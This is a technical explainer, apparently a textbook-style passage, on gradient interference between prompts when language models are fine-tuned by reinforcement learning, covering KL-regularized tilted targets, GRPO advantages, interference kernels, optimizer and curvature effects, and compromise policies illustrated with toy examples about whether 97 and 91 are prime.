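# Gradient interference between prompts in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

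## One set of weights, many prompts

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a language model that can already write fluent text generates responses to prompts. A person, a program or a second model scores the responses, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers in the model, called weights, to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use this method to make models follow instructions and to improve their answers in mathematics and programming. A training set often holds thousands of prompts, and the model answers all of them with the same weights, so an adjustment for one prompt also changes the responses to others, for better or worse. Researchers call this effect interference and usually study it by comparing the gradients for different prompts. The gradient for a prompt is the direction in which a small change to the weights most quickly raises the score of the model's response.

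The prompts "Is 97 a prime number?" and "Is 91 a prime number?" differ by a single digit, but the right answer is yes to the first and no to the second, since 91 is 7 times 13. Suppose a model starts with even odds of "yes" and "no" on both. Training on the first prompt makes "yes" more likely there. Unless the model already treats the two numbers differently, the same training also makes "yes" more likely for 91, where it is wrong. Training on the second prompt then makes "yes" less likely on both.

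### The objective and each prompt's ideal

The model, with weights θ, is a policy π_θ(y|x), a probability distribution over responses y to each prompt x. The reward r(x,y) is the score of a response. For a mathematics problem, it is often 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Reward alone makes a poor objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie, however varied the model's output was before. The usual remedy is a penalty for leaving the reference model π_ref, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the KL divergence, the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree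 and positive otherwise. The full objective is an average over prompts:

J(θ) = E_x [ E_{y∼π_θ(·|x)} r(x,y) − β KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

The positive number β sets the price of moving away from the reference model, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

For one prompt taken alone, the best distribution has an exact formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation, which was already standard by then. The result is the tilted target:

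π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The target distribution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, makes the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the odds between two responses, which equal the reference odds times exp(reward difference/β). Adding five points to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore leaves that prompt's target distribution unchanged.

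On the question about 91, if the reference model gives even odds and "no" earns a reward of 1, the target gives "no" a probability of 73% when β is 1, 88% when β is 0.5, and more than 99.99% when β is 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 as the default in their experiments. As β shrinks towards zero, the target concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference model can produce at all. At ordinary values of β, the reference model's probabilities still matter a good deal. If it gave the only correct response one chance in a million, the target at β = 0.1 would raise that to only about 2%.

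### Separate weights and shared weights

The same derivation gives a way to see what sharing changes. Substituting the tilted target into the objective for a single prompt turns it into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x))

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second penalizes any difference between the policy and the target, and is zero only when they are equal.

If every prompt had its own parameters, flexible enough to represent any distribution over responses, the objective would be an average of terms that share no parameters. The training algorithm could maximize each term without affecting the other prompts, so the 97 question and the 91 question would both reach their targets. Rafailov and colleagues make this assumption when they derive the formula for a "general non-parametric policy class", which in effect lets the policy choose its distribution for each prompt freely.

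A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so it cannot always set its answer to each one independently. Korbak and colleagues note that the target distribution may lie outside the set that a model with a given architecture can represent. In the simplest case, a model has a single adjustable number, its probability of saying "yes" to any question about primes. Every gain on 97, which is prime, is then an equal loss on 91, which is not. Training therefore settles on the even split it began with. Real models have billions of weights and may well fit both prompts, so sharing weights makes a compromise possible but not inevitable. Even when a model can fit both, each training step for one prompt also moves weights that the other uses, so the two may interfere during training.

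### From reward to a change in the weights

Nobody can compute the objective by listing every possible response, so training relies on samples. The policy generates responses, and the algorithm estimates the gradient from them. When the responses come from the current policy itself, the training is on-policy. Leaving the penalty aside for a moment, the policy gradient for one prompt is

∇J_x(θ) = E_{y∼π_θ(·|x)} [ A(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ]

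Here ∇log π_θ(y|x) is the direction in weight space that most quickly makes response y more likely. The advantage A(x,y) is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward on that prompt. Each response contributes a change to the weights that makes it more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if its reward is below. Subtracting a baseline that is the same for all responses to a prompt makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. The same formula includes the KL penalty if β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is first subtracted from the reward.

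Much of the recent work on interference uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. Earlier methods commonly trained a second network to supply the baseline. GRPO takes it from a group of responses to the same prompt, so that, in the description of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an update compares several answers to one question. With four responses to "Is 91 a prime number?" it works like this:

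1. The current policy writes four responses. Two end in "no" and two in "yes".
2. A checker assigns the rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0.
3. The mean reward is 0.5, and so is the standard deviation.
4. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token (word or piece of a word) in a response receives that response's advantage.
5. For each token, the algorithm multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the token's log-probability. It averages these products within each response and then over the four responses.

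The result is the per-prompt gradient. A small step along it makes the two correct responses more likely on the whole and the two wrong ones less likely. GRPO also clips the update, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction its advantage favours. It adds the KL penalty directly to the loss. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and a penalty coefficient of 0.04.

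The size of the advantages depends on how many responses in the group are correct. If one of four is correct, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the gradient. This is common on difficult problems. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, found a correct answer to fewer than half the problems in one mathematics training set, even with 32 attempts at each. Training can still change the model's behaviour on a problem where every attempt fails, but any change due to reward comes from other prompts.

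GRPO as published does not lead exactly to the tilted target. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) derived the algorithm's stationary point, ignoring clipping, and found two reasons for the difference. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the effective strength of the penalty from prompt to prompt, and the penalty term behaves at the stationary point like a KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. For the question about 91 with β = 1, where the tilted target gives "no" a probability of 73%, their formulas give 71% for groups of two responses and 85% in the limit of very large groups. Removing the division and correcting the penalty restores the tilted target. Qu and colleagues use no KL penalty by default, which makes all distributions over correct responses equally good. The tilted target, though exact for the objective above, is therefore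 only approximate for many of the runs that supply the evidence.

### Averaging, and the angle between gradients

Training processes prompts in batches. If a batch has B prompts with gradients g_1 to g_B, the batch gradient is their average, (g_1 + … + g_B)/B. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the reward part of the GRPO update in this form in *GUPO*. The KL penalty is also an average over prompts, so including it keeps the same form. All the prompts in a batch therefore share one update direction, based on their average.

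To see what averaging can do, picture a model with only two weights. Every setting of the weights is a point on a map, and every gradient is an arrow from that point. Say that one prompt's gradient runs four units east and one north, and another's runs two units west and one north. The inner product of two arrows multiplies their eastward parts, multiplies their northward parts and adds the results, counting west as negative east. Here it is −8 + 1 = −7. Dividing by the lengths of both arrows gives the cosine:

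cos(g_1, g_2) = (g_1 · g_2) / (‖g_1‖ ‖g_2‖)

The cosine is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. Here it is about −0.76, an angle of nearly 140 degrees. A negative cosine is called a gradient conflict. The cosine is the basic measure of interference because it predicts how a small step for one prompt affects the other. The average of the two arrows runs one unit east and one north. Its inner product with the second arrow is −2 + 1 = −1, so a small step along the average slightly worsens performance on the second prompt. The first arrow dominates the average because it is longer. The cosine ignores length, so it would not show this on its own.

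*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy model similar to the pair of questions about primes. The model has two weights and receives each prompt as a pair of numbers. One prompt is (1, −0.1), with correct answer 0, and the other is (1, 0.1), with correct answer 1. The probability of answering 1 depends on a weighted sum of the two numbers. Each prompt's gradient is a multiple of its pair, positive if the correct answer is 1 and negative if it is 0. Because the pairs are almost the same and the signs are opposite, the cosine between the gradients is about −0.98.

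Two weights are still enough to get both prompts right, with zero on the first number and a large positive weight on the second. If training starts with both weights at zero, the average gradient is only a tenth as long as either prompt's own gradient, but it points exactly along the second weight. Two prompts' gradients can therefore conflict severely at one moment even when a single set of weights works for both, though the conflict can slow progress towards that solution. Barakat and colleagues built the example to show this effect, so it isn't evidence of how common such pairs are in practice.

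### Prompts as tasks

In multi-task learning, an older problem, engineers train one network on several tasks at once, using an objective that combines the objectives of the tasks. Treating each prompt as a task gives the objective above. Barakat and colleagues draw this analogy explicitly, and add that a task can also be a cluster of prompts of similar difficulty. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) instead groups prompts by subject. It compares the gradients of chat prompts with those of mathematics prompts and counts a negative inner product as a conflict, as one would for two single prompts.

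The analogy between prompts and tasks is useful because methods for detecting and reducing conflict between tasks can also be applied to prompts. But the two settings differ in scale. A multi-task system may have a handful of tasks with plentiful data for each, whereas *DeepSeekMath* trained on about 144,000 questions, each with a noisy gradient estimated from a small group of responses.

The term negative transfer also comes from multi-task learning. It means that a model performs worse on a task because it was trained on other tasks too. Detecting it requires comparing two runs, one with the other tasks and one without, whereas a gradient conflict can be measured from the weights at a single moment in training. Either can occur without the other. Two prompts' gradients may conflict early in a run that ends well for both, as the toy model suggests, and performance on a prompt may decline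 over a long run through changes that no single measurement detected.

Conflict between prompts is also easy to confuse with conflict among the responses to one prompt. Suppose two responses to the question of whether 91 is prime both open by noting that 91 is odd and does not end in 5. The correct response goes on to find the factor 7, while the incorrect one stops there and answers "yes". Their advantages of +1 and −1 then push the probability of the shared opening in opposite directions. This conflict occurs within the gradient for a single prompt, before any averaging over prompts, and Guo and colleagues treat work on it as a separate line of research.

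A single prompt may also have several conflicting rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) includes a form of training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, where the preference may come from either of two objectives. Giving every prompt its own weights would end all conflict between prompts, but it wouldn't resolve this conflict between rewards or remove the pull on a shared opening. Adding the rewards in fixed proportions restores a single tilted target, though someone has to choose the proportions.

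## When two prompts' gradients conflict

For prompts whose responses are either right or wrong, a single number predicts how a small step for one prompt affects another. Let p_θ(x) be the success probability on prompt x, the chance that one response from the current policy is correct. Barakat and colleagues define the interference kernel as the inner product of two prompts' success gradients:

κ_θ(x,x') = ∇p_θ(x) · ∇p_θ(x')

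To see why this is the relevant quantity, take one step of size η for prompt x, which changes the weights from θ to θ + η∇p_θ(x). Any small change δ in the weights alters the success probability on x' by about ∇p_θ(x')·δ. Putting δ = η∇p_θ(x) gives

change in p(x') ≈ η κ_θ(x,x')

With η = 0.5, success on x' rises by about one percentage point if the kernel is 0.02 (positive interference) and falls by the same amount if it is −0.02 (negative interference). Unlike the cosine, κ depends on the lengths of the gradients, so it predicts the size of the effect as well as its direction.

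The kernel is symmetric, so a step on x affects x' as much as an equal step on x' affects x. GRPO breaks this symmetry by dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. When groups are large, this multiplies a prompt's gradient by 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the model's success rate on that prompt, leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and differences in response length. The factor is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 1% of the time. It is always positive, so it doesn't change the sign of the interference.

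A training set contains many prompts, and what matters for the whole set is how each prompt relates to the average. Barakat and colleagues call this the agreement score:

a_θ(x) = ∇p_θ(x) · E_x'[∇p_θ(x')] = E_x'[κ_θ(x,x')]

A gradient step of size η for x changes average success by about ηa_θ(x), and a step of the same size along the average gradient changes success on x by the same amount. The average of these scores over all prompts equals the squared length of the average gradient, so it cannot be negative. Some prompts may still have negative scores, but when all prompts are weighted equally, the positive scores at least offset them. Training for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct, gives more weight to difficult prompts and can make the negative scores outweigh the positive ones.

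### From prompts to single responses

Training does not act on success probabilities directly. It makes particular sampled responses more or less likely, so the same calculation is useful one level down. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, consider an update from one response y to prompt x. The update adds ηA(x,y)∇log π_θ(y|x) to the weights, where A is the advantage. Expanding the log-probability of a response y' to another prompt x' gives

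Δ log π_θ(y'|x') ≈ η A(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) · ∇log π_θ(y'|x')

with an error that shrinks as η². Suppose the inner product between answering "yes" for 97 and answering "yes" for 91 is 2, and η is 0.01. If "yes" for 97 has an advantage of +1, the update makes "yes" for 91 about 2% more likely in relative terms. If the advantage is −1, it makes it about 2% less likely. A batch update adds up such effects from every sampled response.

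The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so an update from another prompt that raises some of them must lower others. The update does harm if it lowers the total probability of the correct ones. The interference kernel measures this effect. It equals p(x)p(x') times the average inner product over pairs of correct responses, one to each prompt, so it is negative when making correct responses to x more likely tends to make correct responses to x' less likely.

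The same harm can look small when measured in probability and large when measured in log-probability. If success on a difficult prompt falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, the success probability falls by only 0.0005, which barely changes the average across prompts. But the log-probability falls by 0.69, and the model needs twice as many attempts, on average, to find a correct response.

Nguyen and colleagues arrange the inner products in a matrix with a row and a column for every prompt-response pair. If every off-diagonal entry were zero, training on one pair would not affect the others, so there would be no negative interference. They treat this as an idealization, since shared parameters produce nonzero entries in practice. It is also not obviously desirable, because a model with no links between prompts could not apply what it learned in training to a new problem.

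### Similar representations, opposite answers

The last layer of a language model shows where the sign of an inner product comes from. Before producing a token, the model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. An output matrix, with one row per token in the vocabulary, turns h into a probability for each possible next token. Write π for the list of these probabilities and e_v for a list with 1 at token v and 0 everywhere else. The difference e_v − π is the prediction error: how far the probabilities are from certainty about v. For the weights in the output matrix, the inner product between the log-probability gradients of token v in one context and token v' in another is a product of two factors:

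(h · h') × [(e_v − π) · (e_v' − π')]

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) derives sums of such products for GRPO. The derivation covers responses to a single question, but the algebra for the output matrix is the same when the contexts come from different prompts. The first factor in each product measures how similarly the model represents the two contexts. The second is positive if making v and v' more likely requires similar changes in the output probabilities, and negative if it requires opposite changes.

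Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible tokens for the two questions about primes, and the model gives them even odds on both. The prediction error is (0.5, −0.5) when the correct answer is "yes" and (−0.5, 0.5) when it is "no". The second factor is then +0.5 if the two prompts have the same correct answer and −0.5 if they have different ones. If h·h' is 10, the gradients' inner product is +5 or −5, and doubling the overlap doubles it in either case, so overlap strengthens help as much as harm. Serious conflict in this layer requires both similar representations and opposite changes in the output. If the hidden vectors are at right angles, these weights cause no interference, however different the answers. Earlier layers contribute further terms, which Deng and colleagues leave out by treating the hidden vectors as freely adjustable.

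Their experiments show the effect within single questions. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight responses and, if some were correct and others incorrect, made one GRPO update from the original weights. On some questions, the correct responses became only slightly more likely, or even less likely. Setting the negative advantages to zero produced much larger gains on many of these questions, so the penalty on incorrect responses had been limiting the gains. In the worst cases, the incorrect responses were often nearly right, which is consistent with the harm passing through similar hidden vectors. Still, removing all negative advantages from a full training run lowered average benchmark performance by 1.3%, so penalizing wrong answers was useful on balance.

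Huang, Xu and Li (2026) measured overlap more directly in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They took correct responses that a 7-billion-parameter model had written to mathematics problems, had another model sort them by solution method, and computed the inner products of their log-probability gradients. The inner products were much more positive for pairs that used the same method than for pairs that used different methods, where they were weak or negative. Like the experiments of Deng and colleagues, this compares responses to one prompt, where even two correct responses compete for the same probability. The result suggests, but does not establish, that shared reasoning steps also affect overlap between prompts.

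An older experiment, in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), separates the effect of opposite routes from the effect of a shared representation. The learner chooses moves rather than words, in two rooms that are each a 20 by 20 grid. The best route runs from the top left to the bottom right in one room and the opposite way in the other. The learner always receives the room number, so it has the information it needs to behave correctly in both. A neural network trained in the first room and then moved to the second lost its ability in the first, while a simpler learner with entirely separate features for each room kept it. Both learners faced the same opposite routes, so the network's loss came from its shared representation.

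### A two-prompt example

Barakat and colleagues' toy model is simple enough to work through by hand. It has two prompts, ψ_1 = (1, −0.1) with correct answer 0 and ψ_2 = (1, 0.1) with correct answer 1. The policy answers 1 with probability σ(θ·ψ), where σ(t) = 1/(1+e^(−t)). This time the policy starts with a bias towards 0, so it answers the first prompt correctly with probability 0.86 and the second with probability 0.10.

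The slope of σ is σ(1−σ), so each success gradient is ψ multiplied by p(1−p), with the sign set by the correct answer:

- ∇p_1 = −0.86 × 0.14 × (1, −0.1) ≈ (−0.120, 0.012)
- ∇p_2 = 0.10 × 0.90 × (1, 0.1) = (0.090, 0.009)

The two gradients' inner product is about −0.0108 + 0.0001 = −0.0107, and the cosine is still about −0.98. To first order, a step of size 1 for the first prompt should therefore lower success on the second from 0.100 to 0.0893. Recomputing the policy after the step gives 0.0898.

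Now suppose the correct answer to the second prompt is also 0. Success on it is then 0.90, and its gradient is (−0.090, −0.009), the reverse of what it was before. The kernel becomes +0.0107 and the cosine +0.98. The step that previously lowered success on the second prompt now raises it from 0.900 to about 0.910. The features, the policy and the strength of the interference are all unchanged.

Changing the features has a different effect. If two prompts have opposite answers and features (1, −s) and (1, s), their kernel is proportional to −(1 − s²). The conflict weakens as s grows and disappears at s = 1, where the two feature vectors are orthogonal. When s > 1, the prompts help each other, because raising the weight on the second feature moves both towards their correct answers.

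When both prompts share a batch, with the original features and opposite answers, the first prompt's agreement score is about 0.002 and the second's is about −0.0013. A small step along the average gradient therefore improves performance on the first prompt, which the model already answers well, and worsens it on the second. The first prompt's gradient is longer because p(1−p) is 0.12 at its success probability of 0.86 but 0.09 at the second's 0.10.

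### What the inner product leaves out

The kernel assumes that the weights move exactly along a gradient. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each coordinate of the step by the recent size of the gradient in that coordinate. Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026), in *MAdam*, work out the consequence for training on several objectives at once. In terms of success probabilities, their result is

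change in p(x') ≈ η ∇p_θ(x')ᵀ M⁻¹ m

where m is a running average of recent gradients and M is a diagonal matrix holding the recent size of each coordinate. For a single objective, and with m close to the current gradient, the rescaled product stays positive. With several objectives, it can have the opposite sign to the raw inner product.

Suppose the gradient is (10, 1) for x and (1, −4) for x'. The raw inner product is 10 − 4 = 6, so a small plain gradient step on x should also improve success on x'. If x is the only prompt in the first batch of a run, Adam's averages contain only its gradient, and Adam moves both coordinates by the same distance η. Success on x' then changes by about η(1 − 4) = −3η. Liu, Saluja and colleagues produce such a reversal in a synthetic problem with two tasks, where Adam's step increases a loss that a plain gradient step would have reduced.

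It is unclear how often this happens in language models, but it could. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) compares gradients for different wordings of the same prompt. Their mean cosine is about 0.54, yet they point in opposite directions on 57% of the trainable parameters in one model and 64% in another. The cosine can thus be positive because the gradients agree on the larger coordinates, even when they disagree on many of the smaller ones, to which Adam gives relatively more weight. Adam also averages in gradients from earlier batches, so comparing two prompts in the current batch shows only part of a step's effect.

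Even for plain gradient steps, the kernel is exact only in the limit of very small ones. Let ℓ be the loss on one prompt, meaning its objective with the sign reversed, and let g be the gradient of ℓ. To find the effect of a displacement δ, follow the straight line from θ to θ + δ and define f(t) = ℓ(θ + tδ). At the start of the line, the slope f'(0) is g·δ and the second derivative f''(0) is δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Expanding f to second order and setting t = 1 gives

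ℓ(θ + δ) − ℓ(θ) ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The kernel accounts only for the first-order term. If a prompt is at its optimum, its gradient is zero, so its inner product with every other gradient is also zero. If training on other prompts then moves the weights by 0.5 in a direction where the curvature is 4, the prompt's loss rises by ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5, even though the inner products were zero before the move. Curvature can also make a large move harmful in a direction where a small one helps. With a slope of −1 and the same curvature, a displacement d changes the loss by −d + 2d². The loss is 0.125 below its starting value at d = 0.25, equal to it at d = 0.5, and 1 above it at d = 1.

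Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, apply this to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. They want to improve a target task while keeping the model's behaviour on a set of reference prompts unchanged. The gain on the target task is first-order. The drift on the reference prompts, which they measure as a KL divergence from the original model, is zero at the start and can never be negative, so it has no first-order term. For small changes, it is

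½ δᵀFδ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π ∇log πᵀ over responses to the reference prompts. This is half the average squared change in log-probability that the response-level formula predicts, so changes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Their best update moves less in directions where F is large. The same expression applies to a prompt that has reached its tilted target: the loss there is a constant plus β times a KL divergence, so a small displacement costs about (β/2)δᵀFδ.

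If the kernel κ is not zero, it correctly predicts the sign of the change in the other prompt's success probability for a small enough step. Barakat and colleagues bound the curvature of the success probability by a constant L, assuming limits on the first and second derivatives of log π. For a step of size η along ∇p_θ(x), the error in the kernel's prediction is then at most ½Lη²‖∇p_θ(x)‖², so the sign is certainly right if η is below 2|κ|/(L‖∇p_θ(x)‖²). Nobody knows L for a large language model, so this bound doesn't show that the steps in actual runs are small enough. In the toy example, the kernel predicts that a step of size 5 for the first prompt will lower the success probability on the second by 0.054, but the actual fall is 0.042. At size 10, the linear prediction takes the success probability below zero.

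One way to avoid the problem is to measure the actual change. In the two-room study, Liu and colleagues define interference as the increase in the learner's prediction error after an update, without using gradients. This measure includes the effects of curvature and any rescaling by the optimizer, but it cannot separate the two.

The curvature term accumulates over a long run. Suppose the weights move a distance of 0.5 in ten equal steps, starting from the prompt's optimum. The first step reduces the prompt's expected reward by 0.005 and the tenth reduces it by 0.095. A measurement at the start would find no conflict, but a later one would, because the prompt now has a gradient that points back towards its optimum. Curvature may therefore be one reason why some runs over several domains do damage despite near-zero cosines. If the prompt is still in the training set, its gradient opposes further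 movement, and the displacement grows only until the opposing gradients balance.

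## The compromise policy and its distance from each prompt's target

Once the opposing gradients balance, the weights stop changing and the model has one policy for all its prompts. If training finds the best weights available, the objective alone determines that policy.

### The average gap

Let w(x) be prompt x's share of the training, with all the shares adding up to one. Multiplying the single-prompt objective, in the form that uses the tilted target π*, by w(x) and adding up over prompts gives

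J(θ) = β Σ_x w(x) log Z(x) − β Σ_x w(x) KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x))

The KL divergence in the second sum is the gap on prompt x, in nats (units of natural logarithm). Only this sum depends on θ, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the average gap. The compromise policy is the policy with the smallest average gap among those the weights can produce. If some setting of the weights matches every target, the smallest average gap is zero and no compromise between prompts is needed.

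Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the equivalence for a single distribution and any restricted set of policies, including sets that don't contain the target. The equivalence also holds for an average over prompts, because averaging only combines the constants from each prompt. The tilted target is also the benchmark in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026), which studies learners whose model of the reward is too simple.

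Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted target as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Training is then variational inference, which means finding the reachable policy closest to the posterior. This separates choosing a bad target from failing to get close to a good one. Their account doesn't include prompts, but when there are several, each has its own posterior and one set of weights has to approximate them all. Interference between prompts is a failure to get close to the target, so it can occur even if every reward is exactly right.

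A policy can minimize this KL divergence and still differ greatly from its target, because the divergence heavily penalizes responses that the target almost never gives but only mildly penalizes omitting responses that it does give. Dymetman shows this in a small example where responses are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence earns a reward of 1 if its first and last tokens match. The policy sees only the previous token when it chooses the next, so it cannot reliably copy the first token into third place. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, although the base model, restricted to correct sequences, gives about half its probability to the six that are not constant. The policy in this example is limited by its architecture rather than by other prompts, but a compromise among prompts minimizes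 the same kind of divergence and may lose variety in the same way.

In practice, training may also fail to reach the compromise policy. The objective is not concave in a neural network's weights, so gradient steps can settle at a local optimum or stall on a plateau. For example, Dymetman studied a version of the three-token example where the policy sees all earlier tokens and can represent the target exactly, and found that gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed when β was small.

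Early stopping, by contrast, leaves gaps that further training would have closed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes stopping at a chosen KL divergence as an implicit penalty, but expresses doubt that Korbak and colleagues' convergence result still holds for it. A gap measured after training therefore includes the effects of both shared weights and incomplete training.

### Two prompts that share one logit

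Suppose a single logit u controls the answer to both questions about primes. The model answers "yes" to each with the same probability p = σ(u), where σ(u) = 1/(1+e^(−u)). The reference model has u = 0, so it answers "yes" and "no" with equal probability. The reward for "yes" is 1 on 97 and 0 on 91, and the rewards for "no" are the reverse. The coefficient β is 0.5.

A reward difference of 1 moves a prompt's target logit by 1/β = 2. The target probability of "yes" is therefore σ(2) = 0.881 for 97 and σ(−2) = 0.119 for 91, and no value of u gives both. For a prompt with target logit t, the gap is

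p(u − t) − log(1 + e^u) + log(1 + e^t)

Its derivative with respect to u is p(1−p)(u − t). Both prompts have the same p because they share u, so the derivative of the average gap is

p(1−p) Σ_i w_i (u − t_i)

This is negative when u is below Σ_i w_i t_i and positive when u is above it, so the compromise logit is the mean of the target logits, weighted by each prompt's share.

| Shares (97 : 91) | Compromise logit | Probability of "yes" | Gap on 97 | Gap on 91 | Average gap |
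|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.434 | 0.434 | 0.434 |
| 3 : 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.083 | 1.007 | 0.314 |

With equal shares, the best policy is the reference model, so neither prompt's success rate improves. With shares of 3:1, the success rate on 91 falls from 0.5 to 0.269, and its gap more than doubles. The average success rate still rises from 0.50 to about 0.62.

At the true optimum, the average reward is at least as high as the reference model's. The reference model's penalty is zero, so a policy whose reward minus penalty is at least as high must also have at least as much reward. This holds only for the average over prompts, and 91 shows that reward can still fall on individual prompts.

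Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and can lower even the average reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the policy class is restricted, the result depends on how many comparisons the data contain for each pair of responses. In the paper's example, a single parameter controls the probabilities of three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. If most comparisons are between the responses worth 2 and 1, DPO makes the best response less likely and lowers the average reward below that of the untrained policy, even with unlimited accurate data.

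The rule for logits extends to prompts that share a whole distribution over many responses. The compromise is then proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the targets, Π_i π*_i(y)^w_i. Let C be the sum of this product over all responses. The average gap of any shared distribution q equals its KL divergence from the geometric mean divided by C, minus log C. The best q makes the divergence zero, so the smallest possible average gap is −log C. When the prompts also share a reference distribution, the compromise is the tilted target for their average reward. Statisticians call this kind of geometric averaging logarithmic pooling. Vojnovic and Yun use the term for the tilted target itself, which pools the reference model with the preferences encoded in the reward.

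Gaps at different values of β are not directly comparable. With equal shares, each gap is log cosh(1/(2β)), which is 0.434 at β = 0.5 and 4.31 at β = 0.1, even though the model answers both questions at even odds in each case. Multiplying by β converts the gaps into units of reward, giving shortfalls of 0.22 at β = 0.5 and 0.43 at β = 0.1.

### One private weight for each prompt

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, study a model in which each prompt has its own weight as well as a shared one. Applied to the primes, the model has a weight a for 97 only, a weight b for 91 only, and a shared weight c that favours "yes" on both. The logit of the correct answer is a + c for 97 and b − c for 91. With the same rewards and β, both logits have a target of 2. Setting a = b = 2 and c = 0 reaches both targets, so the compromise policy has no gap on either prompt.

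The gradients still conflict. In the order (a, b, c), the gradient for 97 is a multiple of (1, 0, 1) and the gradient for 91 is a multiple of (0, 1, −1). The multiplier in each case is β p(1−p)(2 − u), where u is now the logit of the correct answer on that prompt and p = σ(u). It is positive while u is below its target of 2. The two vectors have inner product −1 and length √2 each, so the cosine between the gradients is −1/2 while both prompts are below their targets. In Schaul and colleagues' version, which has no KL penalty, the cosine is −1/2 everywhere.

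The prompts' shares affect the path and speed of training, but not the final policy. When both prompts start at even odds and have equal shares, their contributions to the update of c cancel, while a and b both rise. Each correct answer's logit initially rises half as fast as it would under that prompt's contribution alone, but both success rates still reach 0.881. With shares of 3:1 and small steps, the success rate on 91 first dips from 0.50 to about 0.48, then climbs to the same 0.881.

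Conflict over a single shared logit changes where training ends, while conflict in the model with private weights only slows training. Slow training may need only more steps or a better optimizer. If the model cannot reach all the targets at once, more steps cannot help, and developers have to change the prompts' shares, enlarge the model or train separate ones. The toy model of Barakat and colleagues showed that the cosine between gradients at one moment does not distinguish the two cases.

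### Gradients at the end of training

The gradients at a stationary point, where the average gradient is zero, are more informative. Let g_i be the gradient of the objective on prompt i, including the penalty. At a stationary point, Σ_i w_i g_i = 0. If prompt j has a positive share and its gradient is not zero, moving its term to the other side gives Σ_{i≠j} w_i g_i = −w_j g_j. Taking the inner product of both sides with g_j gives

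g_j · Σ_{i≠j} w_i g_i = −w_j ‖g_j‖² < 0

The gradient for prompt j therefore points opposite to the weighted sum of the others, so it must conflict with at least one of them. For the single shared logit with shares of 3:1, the weighted gradients at the compromise are +0.074 for 97 and −0.074 for 91. In the model with private weights, both gradients are zero at the end, so no conflict remains.

With many prompts, this final conflict may barely show up in pairwise comparisons. Suppose n prompts have equal shares and gradients of equal length that sum to zero. The squared length of the sum is then zero, so the average cosine between pairs must be −1/(n−1), or about −0.001 for 1,000 prompts. An average cosine near zero late in training can therefore occur even when the compromise keeps every prompt from reaching its optimum. Comparing each prompt's gradient with the sum of the others would reveal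 the conflict if the gradient estimates were accurate enough. With only a few responses per prompt, sampling noise makes the estimate nonzero even for a prompt at its optimum.

A zero gradient does not prove that the gap is zero. The factor p(1−p) makes the gradient tiny when the model almost never succeeds, even if the target is far away. A network can also have many stationary points, and prompts that conflict at one may not conflict at another. The argument therefore shows that there is a compromise near the current weights, but not that the architecture makes one unavoidable.

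### A local formula for the compromise

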